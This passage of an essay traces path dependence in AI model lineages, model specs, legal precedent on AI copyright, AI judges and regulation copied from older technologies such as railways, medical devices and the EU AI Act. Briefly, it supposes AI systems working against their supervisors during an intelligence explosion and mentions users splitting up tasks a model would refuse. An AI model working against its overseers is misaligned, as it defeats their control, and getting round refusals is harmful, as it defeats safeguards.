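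Descent is easiest to see among open-weight models, whose internal numbers anyone can download. Most people who want a specialised model adjust an existing one rather than train one from scratch, and others may then adjust the result.

Benjamin Laufer, Hamidah Oderinwale and Jon Kleinberg reconstructed these family trees for *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025), using records of 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them. They compared the models' descriptions much as biologists compare genomes. Related models resembled each other, but two models adapted from the same parent resembled each other more than either resembled the parent, so changes came quickly and tended to go in the same direction. Licences also changed, often from restrictive commercial terms to permissive ones, even where the original developers had forbidden this in terms written specifically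 to bind later versions. Someone who adapts a model has to choose to copy its licence, whereas its internal numbers come with the download.

A few model families supply many of the founders. According to investor Nathan Benaich's *State of AI Report* (2025), more than 40% of new derivative models on Hugging Face are built on Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba, and about 15% on Meta's Llama. For unequal founders, the bottleneck formula adds up the squares of their shares. These two shares alone give at least an 18% chance that two new derivatives picked at random belong to the same family, about the same as if five or six equal families had founded everything. That is a narrow base for a population of this size, but the figure overstates how closely the models are related, since each family contains many separately trained models.

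Llama's share was about 50% in late 2024. The models already derived from it remained, but most people who started something new in 2025 chose a different base model. Llama's strong founding position lasted about a year once a better starting point was available.

### Inertia outside the training data

Forethought describes three further kinds of inertia, all of which work through people. One of them, institutional inertia, comes from the developer. Many teams negotiate a spec, and changing it means negotiating again. The company may have built its training methods around the spec's general form. Billions of conversations have already exposed the current version's worst faults, while a new version could have unknown ones. The people who wrote the old text may also be proud of it. OpenAI confirms that many teams are involved. Dozens of its staff have contributed text to the Model Spec, and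 many departments have to approve each update.

None of this prevents change, but it makes small edits more likely than a new start. This tendency could matter most in what Forethought calls a software intelligence explosion, where AI systems improve their successors so fast that capability doubles every week for two or three months. That would multiply capability by between 256 and about 8,000. Supervisors under such pressure would probably match each new model to the previous spec out of caution, and might not notice they had made a choice. AI could help them rewrite the spec, but Forethought doubts that it would help enough. A better spec is harder to recognise than a faster algorithm, and supervisors who suspected their AI of working against them could hardly let it draft its own rules.

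User-and-developer inertia comes from customers, who get used to a model's manner and write software that relies on its behaviour, for example by assuming that it will refuse plainly harmful requests. This is the switching cost described in the previous section, applied to a founder's choice. It is limited because customers have not yet formed habits or built software around uses of AI that don't exist, and those uses may turn out to be the most important ones.

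OpenAI's GPT-4o is the best-known case. The company removed it from ChatGPT in August 2025, when it launched GPT-5, but brought it back within days after users who were attached to it protested. Their protests delayed its final retirement by about six months, to 13 February 2026, the date given in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*.

Norm-setting inertia depends on public knowledge. Suppose everybody knows the leading models treat politicians of all parties impartially. A government that demanded a loyal model would be visibly breaking a standard, and voters might object. Without that history, the same demand might attract no attention. Forethought thinks this inertia will protect good standards more often than bad ones, but leaves open how strong it will be. It should be stronger if a few companies train all the leading models, and weaker if many companies offer models that behave differently.

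### Does competition wash early choices out?

All of this assumes that developers are free to keep what they started with. *The importance of AI character* (MacAskill and Davidson, 2026) presents the main objection to this assumption, then argues against it. The paper defines character as the stable dispositions that affect how an AI system handles ethically significant situations, such as how honest or obedient it is. According to the objection, companies compete for customers, public approval and military contracts, and will end up with whatever character wins these. Users will then narrow its effects further by telling the model what to do, splitting up tasks it would refuse, or retraining it. In the paper's example, an AI adviser might nudge a company's decision about how much computing power to spend on safety research, but the company's leaders and its market would matter far more.

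They think that this objection is important, and they have four replies:

- **Competition is a loose constraint.** Companies with very different cultures succeed, and Claude, Gemini, ChatGPT and Grok already differ. There may be only a handful of leading developers at the crucial time, or only one, and the market may not have time to punish small mistakes. Users often have no firm view of what they want either.
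- **Some improvements cost almost nothing.** Constitutional crises are rare, so a model's conduct in one will hardly affect its sales, though it could matter enormously.
- **The constraints are themselves path dependent.** If people first meet AI systems with ethical commitments, they may be horrified by one without any. If they first meet obedient tools, they may expect obedience, and companies will build to that expectation.
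- **Some pressures are predictable.** No government will accept a model that might help to overthrow it. Developers could negotiate acceptable rules with powerful groups in advance, instead of waiting for a crisis.

The first two replies show that a company has room to choose a character today, but not that the choice will last, because the same freedom lets the company choose differently next year. Of the four replies, only path dependence makes an early choice last. MacAskill and Davidson support it mainly with plausible stories about public opinion, which they describe as malleable. That malleability makes opinion easier to influence early, but also makes the influence easier to reverse later.

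By analogy with genetics, competition should erase founders' choices about behaviour that customers notice every day, but leave in place the choices it rarely tests. A chatbot's tone would change often, while a rule about military coups could pass unexamined from one version to the next. Early decisions would therefore matter most in rare emergencies, and nobody would know beforehand whether those decisions were good.

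### What two rewrites kept

The history of specs is short but allows a rough test. Anthropic made the more drastic change, announcing a replacement for its 2023 constitution in January 2026. The 2023 version was a list of principles drawn, as Fortune (2026) reports, from sources such as the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights. The replacement, described in *Claude's new constitution* (2026), mostly explains why Claude should act in certain ways, but keeps absolute rules for a few especially dangerous matters. The text grew from about 2,700 words to about 23,000, by the count in *Two Surprising Things About Claude's Constitution*.

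Anthropic replaced its first constitution for Claude after less than three years, even though it had good reason to be proud of it. This is evidence against strong institutional inertia. Anthropic hasn't tried to entrench the new version either, and warns in it that the document is likely to change in important ways. In *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, Mowshowitz agrees that it is far too early to make the document hard to amend, but points out that Anthropic doesn't name who must approve a change.

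Anthropic kept the method, however, and has trained Claude on a written constitution since 2023. *Claude's Constitution* credits several Claude models as contributors to the text. Claude also writes example conversations and ranks possible answers, and Anthropic can use both to train later versions. A model trained on the old list therefore helped to write its replacement and helps to teach it. This could carry old attitudes into later models despite the rewrite. It could equally speed up the change, since the new examples are meant to teach the new text. Nobody has published a measurement that would separate the two effects.

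OpenAI's October 2026 rewrite of its Model Spec changed less than it appears to. The company reorganised the document around faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty, human agency and care, and retired most of its detailed style guidance. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, reports that the company began to call the model "GPT" instead of "the assistant". Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) also lists new defaults on supporting human agency and following social norms.

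In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) compared the old and new texts and judged them similar in philosophy and practice. The "red lines", OpenAI's most basic public commitments, hadn't changed. The chain of command, which dates from the first Model Spec in 2024 and determines whose instructions take priority when they conflict, hadn't fundamentally changed either. But OpenAI now lets users override a rule about controlling side effects, which it had added only in September 2025. It also cut back its instructions to love humanity and be curious, which Mowshowitz regrets because he doesn't think loving humanity is a matter of style.

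Any company that sells AI to businesses needs some way of ranking conflicting instructions, so OpenAI might have invented the chain of command again if it had started from nothing. In that case the chain of command has a constant cause, like the good harbour, and its survival is not evidence of inheritance, even though the style changed and the deep structure stayed, as in the genetic pattern. The cuts to "love humanity" fit that pattern badly, since customers had hardly demanded them. They look like an editorial decision, and editors can overturn a founder's choice without competitive pressure.

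Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic is more informative, because they sell similar products to similar customers. If competition determined an AI's character, their specs should be converging, and in one respect they are. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* gives the need for good judgement in unforeseen situations as a reason for the rewrite, and Anthropic had given much the same reason nine months earlier. Yet OpenAI's spec still consists of rules of action while Anthropic's emphasises character and virtue, and Mowshowitz thinks the contrast has if anything widened. Two companies over a few years are too little evidence for a firm conclusion, but the lasting difference is what one would expect if a founder's approach can persist despite competition.

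Changing a spec also doesn't immediately change the model, and OpenAI admits that its models don't fully follow the new text. In earlier tests, published in March 2026, OpenAI scored successive models against the Model Spec and found broad improvement over time, though a small part of the gain came from judging old models by newer rules. Developers can evidently move their models towards a written target, which suggests that direct inertia is weak for behaviour that has been written down and tested. There is little evidence either way for attitudes that nobody tests.

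Much of the flexibility in this record depends on having time to make changes. OpenAI lists no update to the Model Spec between December 2025 and August 2026, a gap of eight months. An intelligence explosion lasting two or three months could begin and end within such a gap, while the old spec was still in force. Forethought therefore recommends that companies write alternative specs in advance, along with the training data and tests each would need, and try them on small internal models. It also recommends extra care when a model gains a new kind of ability, before people have expectations about how the model should behave. One example is negotiating with people other than the model's own user. Models still do this rarely and inconsistently, and other companies may copy the first default that a company settles on.

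## Legal precedent and laws that stay in force by default

A country's law is much harder to replace than a model spec, which OpenAI or Anthropic can replace whenever their own staff agree to. Old law comes to govern new things because courts follow earlier rulings and extend them by analogy, and because statutes stay in force until somebody gathers the votes to repeal them.

In common-law countries such as Britain and the United States, a court must follow the rulings of the courts above it. When a new kind of case arrives, judges look for an older one that resembles it in the respects that mattered to the earlier ruling. They can extend that ruling or explain why the new facts differ. In 1946 the US Supreme Court heard the case of Thomas Causby, a chicken farmer whose birds had killed themselves in panic as military aircraft flew low overhead. An old maxim held that whoever owns the land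 owns everything above it. The Court dropped the maxim for ordinary flights, since every airline would otherwise be trespassing on thousands of properties. But it still protected the air just above the ground, and it ruled for Causby.

If a statute is worded broadly enough, a judge can apply it to a new technology without first finding a resemblance to an older one. In 2016 the FBI relied on the All Writs Act of 1789 when it tried to make Apple unlock an iPhone.

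### Why the order of cases matters

Oona Hathaway's *Path Dependence in the Law* (2001) applies three strands of path dependence theory to the common law. One is increasing returns. Lawyers learn a rule and firms write contracts around it, so each year of use makes it harder to abandon. Another comes from evolutionary biology, where long periods of stability alternate with short bursts of change. On this view, a litigant or reformer has the most influence while a legal question is still new.

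The remaining strand is sequencing, where the order in which a court considers its options affects which one it ends up with. Suppose three judges rank three possible rules as follows:

- Judge 1: A, then B, then C
- Judge 2: B, then C, then A
- Judge 3: C, then A, then B

If the first case is a choice between A and B, A wins by two votes to one. If a later case is between A and C, C wins. A majority would prefer B to C, but precedent prevents the court from reconsidering B, which it has already rejected. If the first case had been between B and C, the court would have ended up with A.

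Precedent lets people predict the consequences of what they do. But *The Path Dependence of the Law* argues that judges who see nothing new in a case don't have to justify the rule they apply, so they are less likely to notice that conditions have changed. In *Path Dependence and Legal Development*, Bell argues that how far a rule can change depends largely on how many other parts of the law rely on it.

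### Do bad rules get replaced?

Two arguments from 1977 suggest that precedent won't protect inefficient rules for long. Paul Rubin's *Why Is the Common Law Efficient?* points out that an inefficient rule costs its losers more than it gives its winners. If both sides expect to face the rule again, they have more reason to fight it in court than to settle. George Priest's *The Common Law Process and the Selection of Efficient Rules* argues that inefficient rules tend to be overturned even if judges don't care about efficiency, because those rules come before courts more often.

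Suppose litigants challenge a bad rule in 20% of years and a good one in 5%, and judges decide every challenge by tossing a coin. Each year, 10% of bad rules then become good and 2.5% of good rules become bad. In the long run, 80% of rules are good, even though no judge has tried to improve them.

If judges follow precedent in nine challenges out of ten and toss the coin in the tenth, the long-run share of good rules is still 80%. But half of the remaining gap then takes about 55 years to close, compared with about five when judges always toss the coin. Rubin and Priest could therefore be right about the long run even if their mechanism has little effect during a technological transition that lasts a decade.

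The mechanism can also fail altogether. If every failed challenge adds another precedent in the rule's favour, frequent litigation may entrench a bad rule instead of removing it. Rubin himself noted that if only one side has a lasting interest in the rule, the law will drift towards that side. In the best direct test, *The Evolution of a Legal Rule* (Niblett, Posner and Shleifer, 2010) tracked one rule about construction disputes through 461 appeals in American state courts between 1970 and 2005. The law didn't settle on any stable answer, efficient or otherwise, and it developed differently in different states. The study covers only one rule in one industry, but the efficiency argument should work best in commercial disputes of this kind.

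### Copyright and the training of language models

Developers have copied millions of books to train language models, usually without asking. Whether American law allows this depends on "fair use", a doctrine that permits some copying without permission. Its core goes back to an 1841 dispute over a biography that reprinted George Washington's letters. Congress put it into statute in 1976 as four factors: the purpose of the copying, the nature of the original, the amount copied, and the effect on the original's market. In a 1994 case about a rap parody, the Supreme Court gave new weight to whether a use is "transformative", meaning roughly that it adds something new for a different purpose.

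Judges then extended the test to computers. In 2015 an appeals court allowed Google to scan millions of books for a search engine that displayed short extracts. In 2023, however, the Supreme Court ruled against the Andy Warhol Foundation for licensing a Warhol portrait to a magazine, because the portrait served much the same purpose as the photograph it was based on. AI developers and authors therefore each had a recent precedent to argue from.

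The first US appeals court decision on copyright and AI training concerned ROSS Intelligence, a start-up that built a search engine for lawyers. ROSS asked to license material from Westlaw, Thomson Reuters' legal database, but Thomson Reuters refused because ROSS was a competitor. A contractor then wrote about 25,000 training memos for ROSS. Thousands of the questions in them came from Westlaw's headnotes, which are editors' short summaries of points in public-domain court rulings.

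In 2023 the trial judge, Stephanos Bibas, thought a jury should decide whether headnotes that closely follow a court's own words are original enough for copyright. He reversed that opinion in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc* (Bibas, 2025) after comparing the headnote writer to a sculptor, who creates something by choosing what to cut away from a block of marble. He found that ROSS had infringed 2,243 headnotes and that the copying wasn't fair use. The new analogy helped change the result, though the statute and the facts were the same. Bibas later called the issues "hard", as Cleary Gottlieb's *The Open Questions in US Generative AI Copyright Litigation* notes, and sent them to the appeals court before trial.

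That court agreed with the second decision in September 2026. In *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*, Judge Tamika Montgomery-Reeves (2026) wrote for the court that the dispute was "no more than an ordinary copyright case". Westlaw and ROSS both used headnotes to help people find law. According to *Fair Use Looks Past the Model* (Brinsa, 2026), the court found ROSS's use "minimally transformative, at best", even though its customers never saw a headnote. The court distinguished Google's book search, which could send readers to buy the books, from ROSS's product, which was meant to replace Westlaw. It also rejected a comparison with older software cases, where copying had been necessary to make programs work together. ROSS could have used ten million free court rulings but chose the headnotes because they were easier.

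The analogy fit fairly well there because ROSS's system generated no text of its own and competed directly with its source. It fit less well in June 2025, when two California judges ruled on models that generate text. Crowell & Moring's *AI Companies Prevail in Path Breaking Decisions on Fair Use* (2025) describes both rulings, made two days apart, as wins for the developers. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup held that training on books was fair use but that keeping a library of pirated copies wasn't. Alsup compared the authors' fear of competition to a complaint about teaching schoolchildren to write well.

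In *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria rejected that comparison because one person with a language model can produce an enormous number of competing books, while a child who learns to write produces only one person's work. He thought these books could harm authors' markets even if no single output copied a particular book. But the thirteen authors who sued had given almost no evidence of this harm, and PayAuthors' *Kadrey v. Meta* (2026) explains that they needed to win decisively on this point because the judge considered the use highly transformative. The law professor Jorge Contreras (2026) summarises the ruling as holding that training is usually not fair use, but that Meta won because of poor lawyering.

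Chhabria has the better of this exchange. Copyright has never restricted learning, and EFF, a digital-rights group, argues that restricting it for machines would endanger it for everyone. But lawmakers set that rule when a learner could read and write only a limited amount. Applying the same rule to a machine that can serve millions of people at once changes its effect on authors. Chhabria's alternative strains the doctrine too, since courts have usually looked for harm to the market for a particular work. In the litigation against OpenAI, Sag (2026) argues in *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag* that individual rights are a poor fit for a collective harm of this kind. In the same litigation, Copyright Alliance (2026) contends that developers could buy licences in an existing market and that the book-search and software precedents don't apply.

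The fair-use test is also hard to apply to a general-purpose model because the test examines a particular use, and such a model has thousands. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Seeks Fair-Use Ruling on Claude's Training With Song Lyrics* (2026) reports that the judge in a case over Anthropic's training on song lyrics heard arguments on 21 October 2026 without ruling. Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'* describes a later hearing at which she complained that she couldn't get clear answers about which categories of output were at issue. The main case against OpenAI was also undecided in late November. The Authors Guild's *Fair Use Goes to the Judge* (2026) reports that the parties had filed their final briefs and were waiting for a hearing date.

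Precedent has so far determined which questions judges consider more reliably than how they answer them. Every judge worked through the same four factors, but they disagreed about what the factors implied. Other countries started from different law, and their disputes over AI training differ as a result. Japan in 2018 and the European Union in 2019 passed copyright exceptions for the computer analysis of text, before chatbots were a commercial product, and those exceptions now shape the disputes there. These differences are fairly good evidence of path dependence, because the technology is much the same everywhere.

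The cases also fit Hathaway's point about sequence. The first American appeals ruling on AI training came five years after ROSS had closed and concerns an unusually direct competitor. Later courts will have to follow it or explain why their facts differ. Rubin and Priest's mechanism depends on parties continuing to litigate, but a rich defendant can pay them to stop. Anthropic settled with the authors in *Bartz* for $1.5 billion, which The Law Reporters' *AI Copyright Battles Enter Pivotal Year as US Courts Weigh 'Fair Use'* calls the largest known copyright payout in American history. No appeals court will now review Alsup's ruling on fair use.

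### The surplus that the government buys

In August 1935, when the Depression had pushed down farm prices, Congress passed a provision known as Section 32. It reserves 30% of each year's customs receipts for the Department of Agriculture to support demand for farm products, partly by buying surpluses. The appropriation is permanent, so Congress doesn't have to renew it. The department still buys meat, fruit and vegetables this way and gives them to schools and food banks.

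Suppose cultured meat becomes cheaper and better than farmed chicken, and shoppers stop buying the farmed kind. Chicken farmers would have a surplus in the ordinary sense. They could ask the department to buy it, and the money would be available because the funding depends on imports, not on demand for chicken. Farmers who stayed in business would have a reason to defend the law.

But officials choose what to buy and could spend the money on vegetables. Congress also sends most of the fund to school meals. Surplus purchases usually amount to a few billion dollars at most, while American farmers sell well over $200 billion of animal products a year. Section 32 could therefore keep a remnant of animal farming going, but not today's industry. The law now also helps feed children, which Congress didn't emphasise when it passed the law, and this probably protects it better than its original purpose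 does.

Whether a law states an amount in dollars or as a percentage affects how well it holds up as the economy grows. The Seventh Amendment, ratified in 1791, guarantees a jury in federal civil cases worth more than twenty dollars. That threshold is still in force, but inflation has made it almost meaningless. Section 32 takes a percentage of customs revenue, so if trade grew tenfold after an AI transition and tariff rates stayed the same, the fund would grow tenfold too.

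Farm law also shows how a suspended statute can come back into force. Congress passes a new farm bill every few years, and each one suspends price-support laws from 1938 and 1949 without repealing them. When a farm bill lapsed in 2012, the Department of Agriculture faced an obligation to support milk at roughly twice the market price. Congress extended the bill at the start of January 2013, just in time to avoid this. Some legislators like this arrangement because the threat of returning to the old laws forces everyone to negotiate.

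### When AI applies the law

Human judges don't follow precedent as closely as legal theory suggests. Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn gave American federal judges 55 minutes to decide an appeal in an international war crimes case. They varied whether the lower court's decision agreed with precedent and whether the file portrayed the defendant sympathetically. The precedent had no detectable effect on the judges' decisions, while the portrayal had a large one. In their written reasons, the judges discussed the precedent but didn't mention the portrayal.

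Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, gave the same case to OpenAI's GPT-4o and got the opposite result. Precedent strongly affected the model's decisions, and sympathy didn't. Law students who had taken the test behaved like the model. Prompts meant to make GPT-4o decide more like the judges didn't work.

The comparison rests on 31 judges, or about eight for each version of the case. With so few, only an effect of about 35 percentage points or more would stand out clearly from chance, so the comparison could have missed a considerable influence of precedent. Repeated runs of one model are also more like questioning one judge many times than questioning many judges.

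Posner and Saran repeated a different experiment in *Silicon Formalism* (2026), this time with GPT-5. In the original, 61 federal judges decided which state's law governed a car accident. GPT-5 gave the legally correct answer every time, and the judges gave it 52% of the time. Sympathy didn't measurably sway the judges here, so it can't explain their departures from the law. Some of them were also applying a flexible standard, which makes it harder to call any answer wrong. Together, the two experiments are decent evidence that language models apply the law they are given more strictly than judges do, but weaker evidence about why judges depart from it.

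Posner and Saran (2025), in *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making*, conclude that courts should use AI to support judges, not replace their judgement. A judge who bends a rule for a sympathetic defendant may be biased, or may have noticed that the rule works badly. If AI judges removed both kinds of departure, the law would lose one of the ways it adapts. Software that only sorts cases could have a similar effect. Brazil's Supreme Federal Court has developed a system called Victor to match incoming appeals to legal questions the court has already taken up. A wrong match would hide whatever was new in the appeal that might have led a judge to reconsider the rule.

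AI judges that strictly follow precedent wouldn't necessarily preserve old law. When a supreme court overturns a precedent today, lower courts can take years to absorb the change, and some resist it. AI judges could all apply the new rule immediately. The law would then change less between major rulings and more abruptly after one.

### Cheap lawsuits and cheap drafting

AI could also make old rules easier to challenge. Many people live with a bad rule because challenging it would cost more than they would gain, and more of them would go to court if AI could research and write their cases cheaply. In the earlier example, where judges usually follow precedent, ten times as many challenges would cut the 55 years back to about five. But if AI judges departed from precedent only a tenth as often as human judges, the two changes would cancel out. The law would change fastest with AI lawyers arguing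 before human judges, provided the judges have time to read what the lawyers file. If they don't, they may dismiss more cases on familiar grounds.

Statutes are harder to repeal this way, because the main obstacle is getting a bill approved, not drafting it. The US Congress passed 274 laws in the two years to January 2025, and each needed the House, the Senate and usually the president to agree. AI can draft a repeal bill in minutes, but the bill would still need the same approval.

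Regulations are easier to undo, since the agencies that wrote them can usually withdraw them. In July 2025 the Washington Post reported that DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting office, had built an AI tool to search about 200,000 federal regulations for ones that no statute required, with the aim of eliminating half. Many old rules stay in force only because no one has reviewed them, and a tool like this removes that protection. It is less effective against rules like Section 32, whose beneficiaries know about them and will defend them.

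## Regulation copied from earlier technologies

Legislators can also extend old rules to a new technology by copying them into a new statute. The copy is a separate law, so it can stay in force after legislators repeal the original. Congress abolished the Interstate Commerce Commission, America's railway regulator, at the start of 1996, yet telephone companies still have duties that Congress copied from the railway statute.

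Drafters copy old rules for practical reasons, which can apply even if those rules worked badly. Judges have already interpreted the old wording, and American courts generally presume that a legislature that reuses a phrase intends its settled meaning. An existing agency has trained staff who can start work at once. Companies have paid lawyers to learn the old rules and will often lobby for similar ones.

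In *125 Years Since the Interstate Commerce Act*, Kearney, Speta and colleagues follow one such scheme across a century of American law. A railway had to publish its prices, file them with the Interstate Commerce Commission and charge exactly what it had filed. Congress and the states extended the idea to trucks, buses, barges, airlines, telephones, gas and electricity. Some of these industries were natural monopolies and others, such as trucking, were competitive, so a shared economic problem can't explain why they all got the same rules.

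One contributor, Thomas Merrill, thinks filing was popular because it gave the public the impression of comprehensive regulation at little cost. Hardly anyone read the filings, which piled up in agency offices and later in warehouses. Merrill doesn't test this theory, and he grants that public prices ended secret discounts. But his theory explains the spread of filing to competitive industries better than the idea that each industry needed the rules.

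### From railways to telephones and broadcasting

In the 1880s, big shippers such as Standard Oil paid lower railway rates than small farmers. The Interstate Commerce Act of 1887 required railways to charge "reasonable and just" rates, banned unjust discrimination between customers, and created the Interstate Commerce Commission (ICC) to administer both rules.

Congress then began to extend the railway statute to other industries. FERC's *Legislative History* (2020) recounts that the Hepburn Act of 1906 made interstate oil pipelines common carriers, which must serve any customer on reasonable terms. The rules needed little change because pipelines, like railways, carry other people's goods for a fee. In 1910 Congress added telephone and telegraph companies. Many callers depended on one telephone company much as farmers depended on one railway, even though calls aren't freight. However, the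 ICC was busy with railways and gave telephones little attention.

In 1934 Congress gave the job to a new agency, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC). The *Communications Act of 1934* lists among its purposes centralising powers that several agencies had held. The rules stayed mostly the same in substance, and telephone companies still had to charge reasonable prices, avoid unjust discrimination and file their prices in advance. *History of Computer Communications* describes this as the point when the transport metaphor formally entered telecommunications law.

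Since 1920 a railway had needed a certificate of "public convenience and necessity" before it could build a new line. Congress used almost the same phrase in 1927 as the test for a radio licence, and kept it in 1934. In 1933 the U.S. Supreme Court held that the phrase was definite enough to be lawful, citing a railway case in its opinion, which NAB Reports reprinted for broadcasters.

But Congress also declared that broadcasters were not common carriers, so a station could choose its own programmes and refuse a speaker. In 1940 the U.S. Supreme Court added that the FCC did not have to weigh financial harm to a rival station, in itself, when it granted a licence. Broadcasting rules therefore largely allowed competition, even though they borrowed a phrase from railway regulation, where certificates had been used partly to keep out wasteful duplicate lines.

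The U.S. Senate's *Telecommunications Competition and Deregulation Act of 1995* (1995) explains that Congress passed a separate law for cable television in 1984 because cable companies were neither common carriers nor broadcasters, and so fitted neither half of the 1934 Act. The first cable systems dated from the late 1940s, so this gap in the law lasted more than thirty years.

The price-filing rule caused trouble for the opposite reason, because it still applied after the monopoly had gone. By the early 1990s several companies competed for long-distance calls, and the FCC had for years excused AT&T's rivals from filing. In 1994 the Supreme Court ruled that the FCC had no power to excuse them. The Court reasoned that price filing was central to the telephone rules, and it quoted a 1907 railway decision in support. Well-tested wording makes an older law attractive to copy, but here it also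 made the copy hard to adapt. Congress had to pass another statute, in 1996, before the FCC could waive the requirement.

Supporters of "net neutrality", who want to stop internet providers from favouring some traffic, now often cite the bans on discrimination of 1887 and 1934. James Speta, in Kearney and colleagues, objects that those bans belonged to a larger system. Regulators also limited entry and made sure carriers recovered their costs, and they often required discrimination, for example by having businesses pay more than households for telephone service. Copying only the ban leaves out the rules that let carriers afford it. In January 2025 a federal appeals court rejected the FCC's latest attempt to put broadband under the telephone rules.

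### Medical devices and their predecessors

American law lets many new medical devices onto the market by comparing each one with an older device. When Congress first required general safety reviews for devices in 1976, it let most of the thousands already on sale stay, and let manufacturers sell similar new devices without a full review. Under this "510(k)" route, a manufacturer shows the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that its device is "substantially equivalent" to a predicate, meaning a device already legally on sale. The new device must have the same intended use as the predicate. Its technology can differ if the difference raises no new kind of safety question and the device is about as safe and effective.

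Of the 1,614 AI-enabled medical devices on the FDA's list in September 2026, 1,553 (96%) came through 510(k), according to *The Current State Of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (Mesko, 2026). Another 40 came through De Novo, a route for low- or moderate-risk devices with no predicate. Only 21 went through premarket approval, which is for high-risk devices and requires clinical evidence.

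Software that finds broken bones shows how a chain of predicates grows. In 2018 the FDA authorised OsteoDetect, which marks wrist fractures on adults' X-rays. It had no predicate, so its maker, Imagen, took the De Novo route and submitted a test on 1,000 images and a study with 24 clinicians. Imagen then used OsteoDetect as the predicate for FractureDetect (2020), which covers about a dozen parts of the adult body. The French company Gleamer used FractureDetect as the predicate for BoneView (2022), and BoneView as the predicate for a 2023 version that also covers children's X-rays. The purpose, helping a clinician to spot a fracture, and the general form of the tests stayed the same throughout, while the body parts, the algorithm, the manufacturer and finally the patients changed.

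The makers tested each new version rather than relying only on its resemblance to earlier ones, but small permitted differences can still add up. Suppose each device finds 2% fewer fractures than its predicate, a gap too small for a typical study to detect. After ten steps, the newest device would find 18% fewer than the original. Competition usually pushes accuracy up, but comparing each device with the latest predicate wouldn't reveal a slow decline.

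There is some evidence that devices' tasks drift, though not that their performance does. Muehlematter, Bluethgen and Vokinger (2023) traced the predicates of AI devices that the FDA had cleared between 2019 and 2021. More than a third had a direct predicate without AI, and in radiology the task often changed along the chain. An example from an older technology suggests that long chains can be risky. Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg (2013) traced a metal hip implant, which its maker had recalled in 2010, back through 95 earlier devices.

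Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, could link only 34 of the devices to a registered prospective trial. Three had evidence on outcomes such as deaths or readmissions. Lunde names reliance on predicates as one of the obstacles to better testing. Counting registered trials probably makes the devices look less tested than they are, because software can be tested on stored scans without one. Such a test can show that the software finds fractures, but not whether patients recover better.

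No device on the list used generative AI as of September 2026. In August the FDA (2026) asked for comments on how to assess such devices before and after sale. A chatbot that discusses any symptom has no narrow intended use, so it has no obvious predicate. The first one authorized through De Novo would become a predicate for later chatbots, which would also have to meet the conditions the FDA attached to it.

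### From product safety to the EU AI Act

Europe's governments used to negotiate the technical details of each product law themselves, which took years. In 1985 they agreed on a "New Approach", under which legislators set only broad safety requirements and leave the details to standards bodies. A product that meets the official ("harmonised") standards is presumed to comply with the law. The manufacturer assesses the product's conformity, or for some riskier products pays an independent "notified body" to do so, and then adds the CE mark. In 2008 the EU adopted model articles to be copied into future product laws.

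The European Commission modelled its 2021 proposal for the AI Act on EU product-safety law. It kept the standards, conformity assessments, notified bodies and CE mark, and replaced the manufacturer with the "provider" of an AI system. But it had to widen the idea of harm beyond physical injury, because a faulty recruitment system can treat people unfairly. The Act's high-risk category therefore includes a list of uses such as recruitment, credit scoring and policing. Engineers have no test for how much unfairness is acceptable, as they do for the load at which a lift cable snaps.

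Whether a system is high-risk depends mainly on its "intended purpose", the use that its provider specifies in instructions, advertising and technical documents. This test works for a lift, or for software that only ranks job applicants, but a general-purpose model can rank applicants, write poems and plan a chemistry experiment. Under the original proposal, its developer could have avoided most duties by naming no high-risk use. A firm that built a recruitment tool on the model would then have had to vouch for training data it had never seen.

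The Council, which represents national governments, and the European Parliament therefore added a chapter to the AI Act that regulates general-purpose models by their capabilities (European Parliament Research, *AI Act*, 2025). Developers must document their models, give information to firms that build on them, and publish a summary of the training content. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Developers of models with systemic risk must also assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents.

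The main delay came from the standards process, a part of the scheme that the EU had copied closely. In May 2023 the Commission asked the standards bodies for standards on high-risk AI. They missed the deadline of April 2025 and then a new one in August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management. The Commission hasn't requested any standards for general-purpose models. It recommends a code of practice, which doesn't carry the same presumption of compliance as the standards.

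The Commission proposed amendments in November 2025. Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI* reports that disagreement over the Act's list of older product laws then delayed a deal. The resulting law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before many of the high-risk rules would have applied. It postponed the rules on listed uses from August 2026 to December 2027, citing delays in the standards and in the creation of national authorities. It also postponed the rules for AI inside regulated products from August 2027 to August 2028.

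*A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) calls the changes more cosmetic than real and argues that Brussels only bought time. That seems right about the basic design, but the change for machinery is substantial. Lawmakers took AI in machines out of most of the Act and told the Commission to write matching requirements into the machinery law. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* describes the protection as relocated, not dropped. Product law, which supplied the AI Act's framework, is now taking on AI rules from the Act. The amendments also let existing notified bodies assess high-risk AI in products for 18 months, under certain conditions, while they seek designation under the Act, which shows the value of having staff already in place.

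Under the amendments, software now counts as a "safety component" only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce danger, which gives more weight to the provider's own description of its purpose. But a new ban on systems that generate sexual images of real people without their consent also covers systems that weren't designed for this, if such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result and the provider has failed to take reasonable precautions. Judging a system by its foreseeable output suits general-purpose models better, because a provider can't escape the rule by describing the product narrowly.

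### Drugs, aircraft and reactors

Some proposals would copy stricter schemes. Andrew Tutt's *An FDA for Algorithms* (2017) argued for an agency that could keep the most dangerous algorithms off the market until their makers had shown they were safe. The attraction is that drug companies run expensive trials largely because they can't sell a drug without them. The main objection is that a trial tests a fixed substance on patients with a particular illness, whereas a general-purpose model has thousands of uses and its developer keeps changing it. In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), Carpenter and Ezell list the difficulty of defining the product among several reasons why drug-style approval fits AI poorly, though they think better testing methods could overcome some of them.

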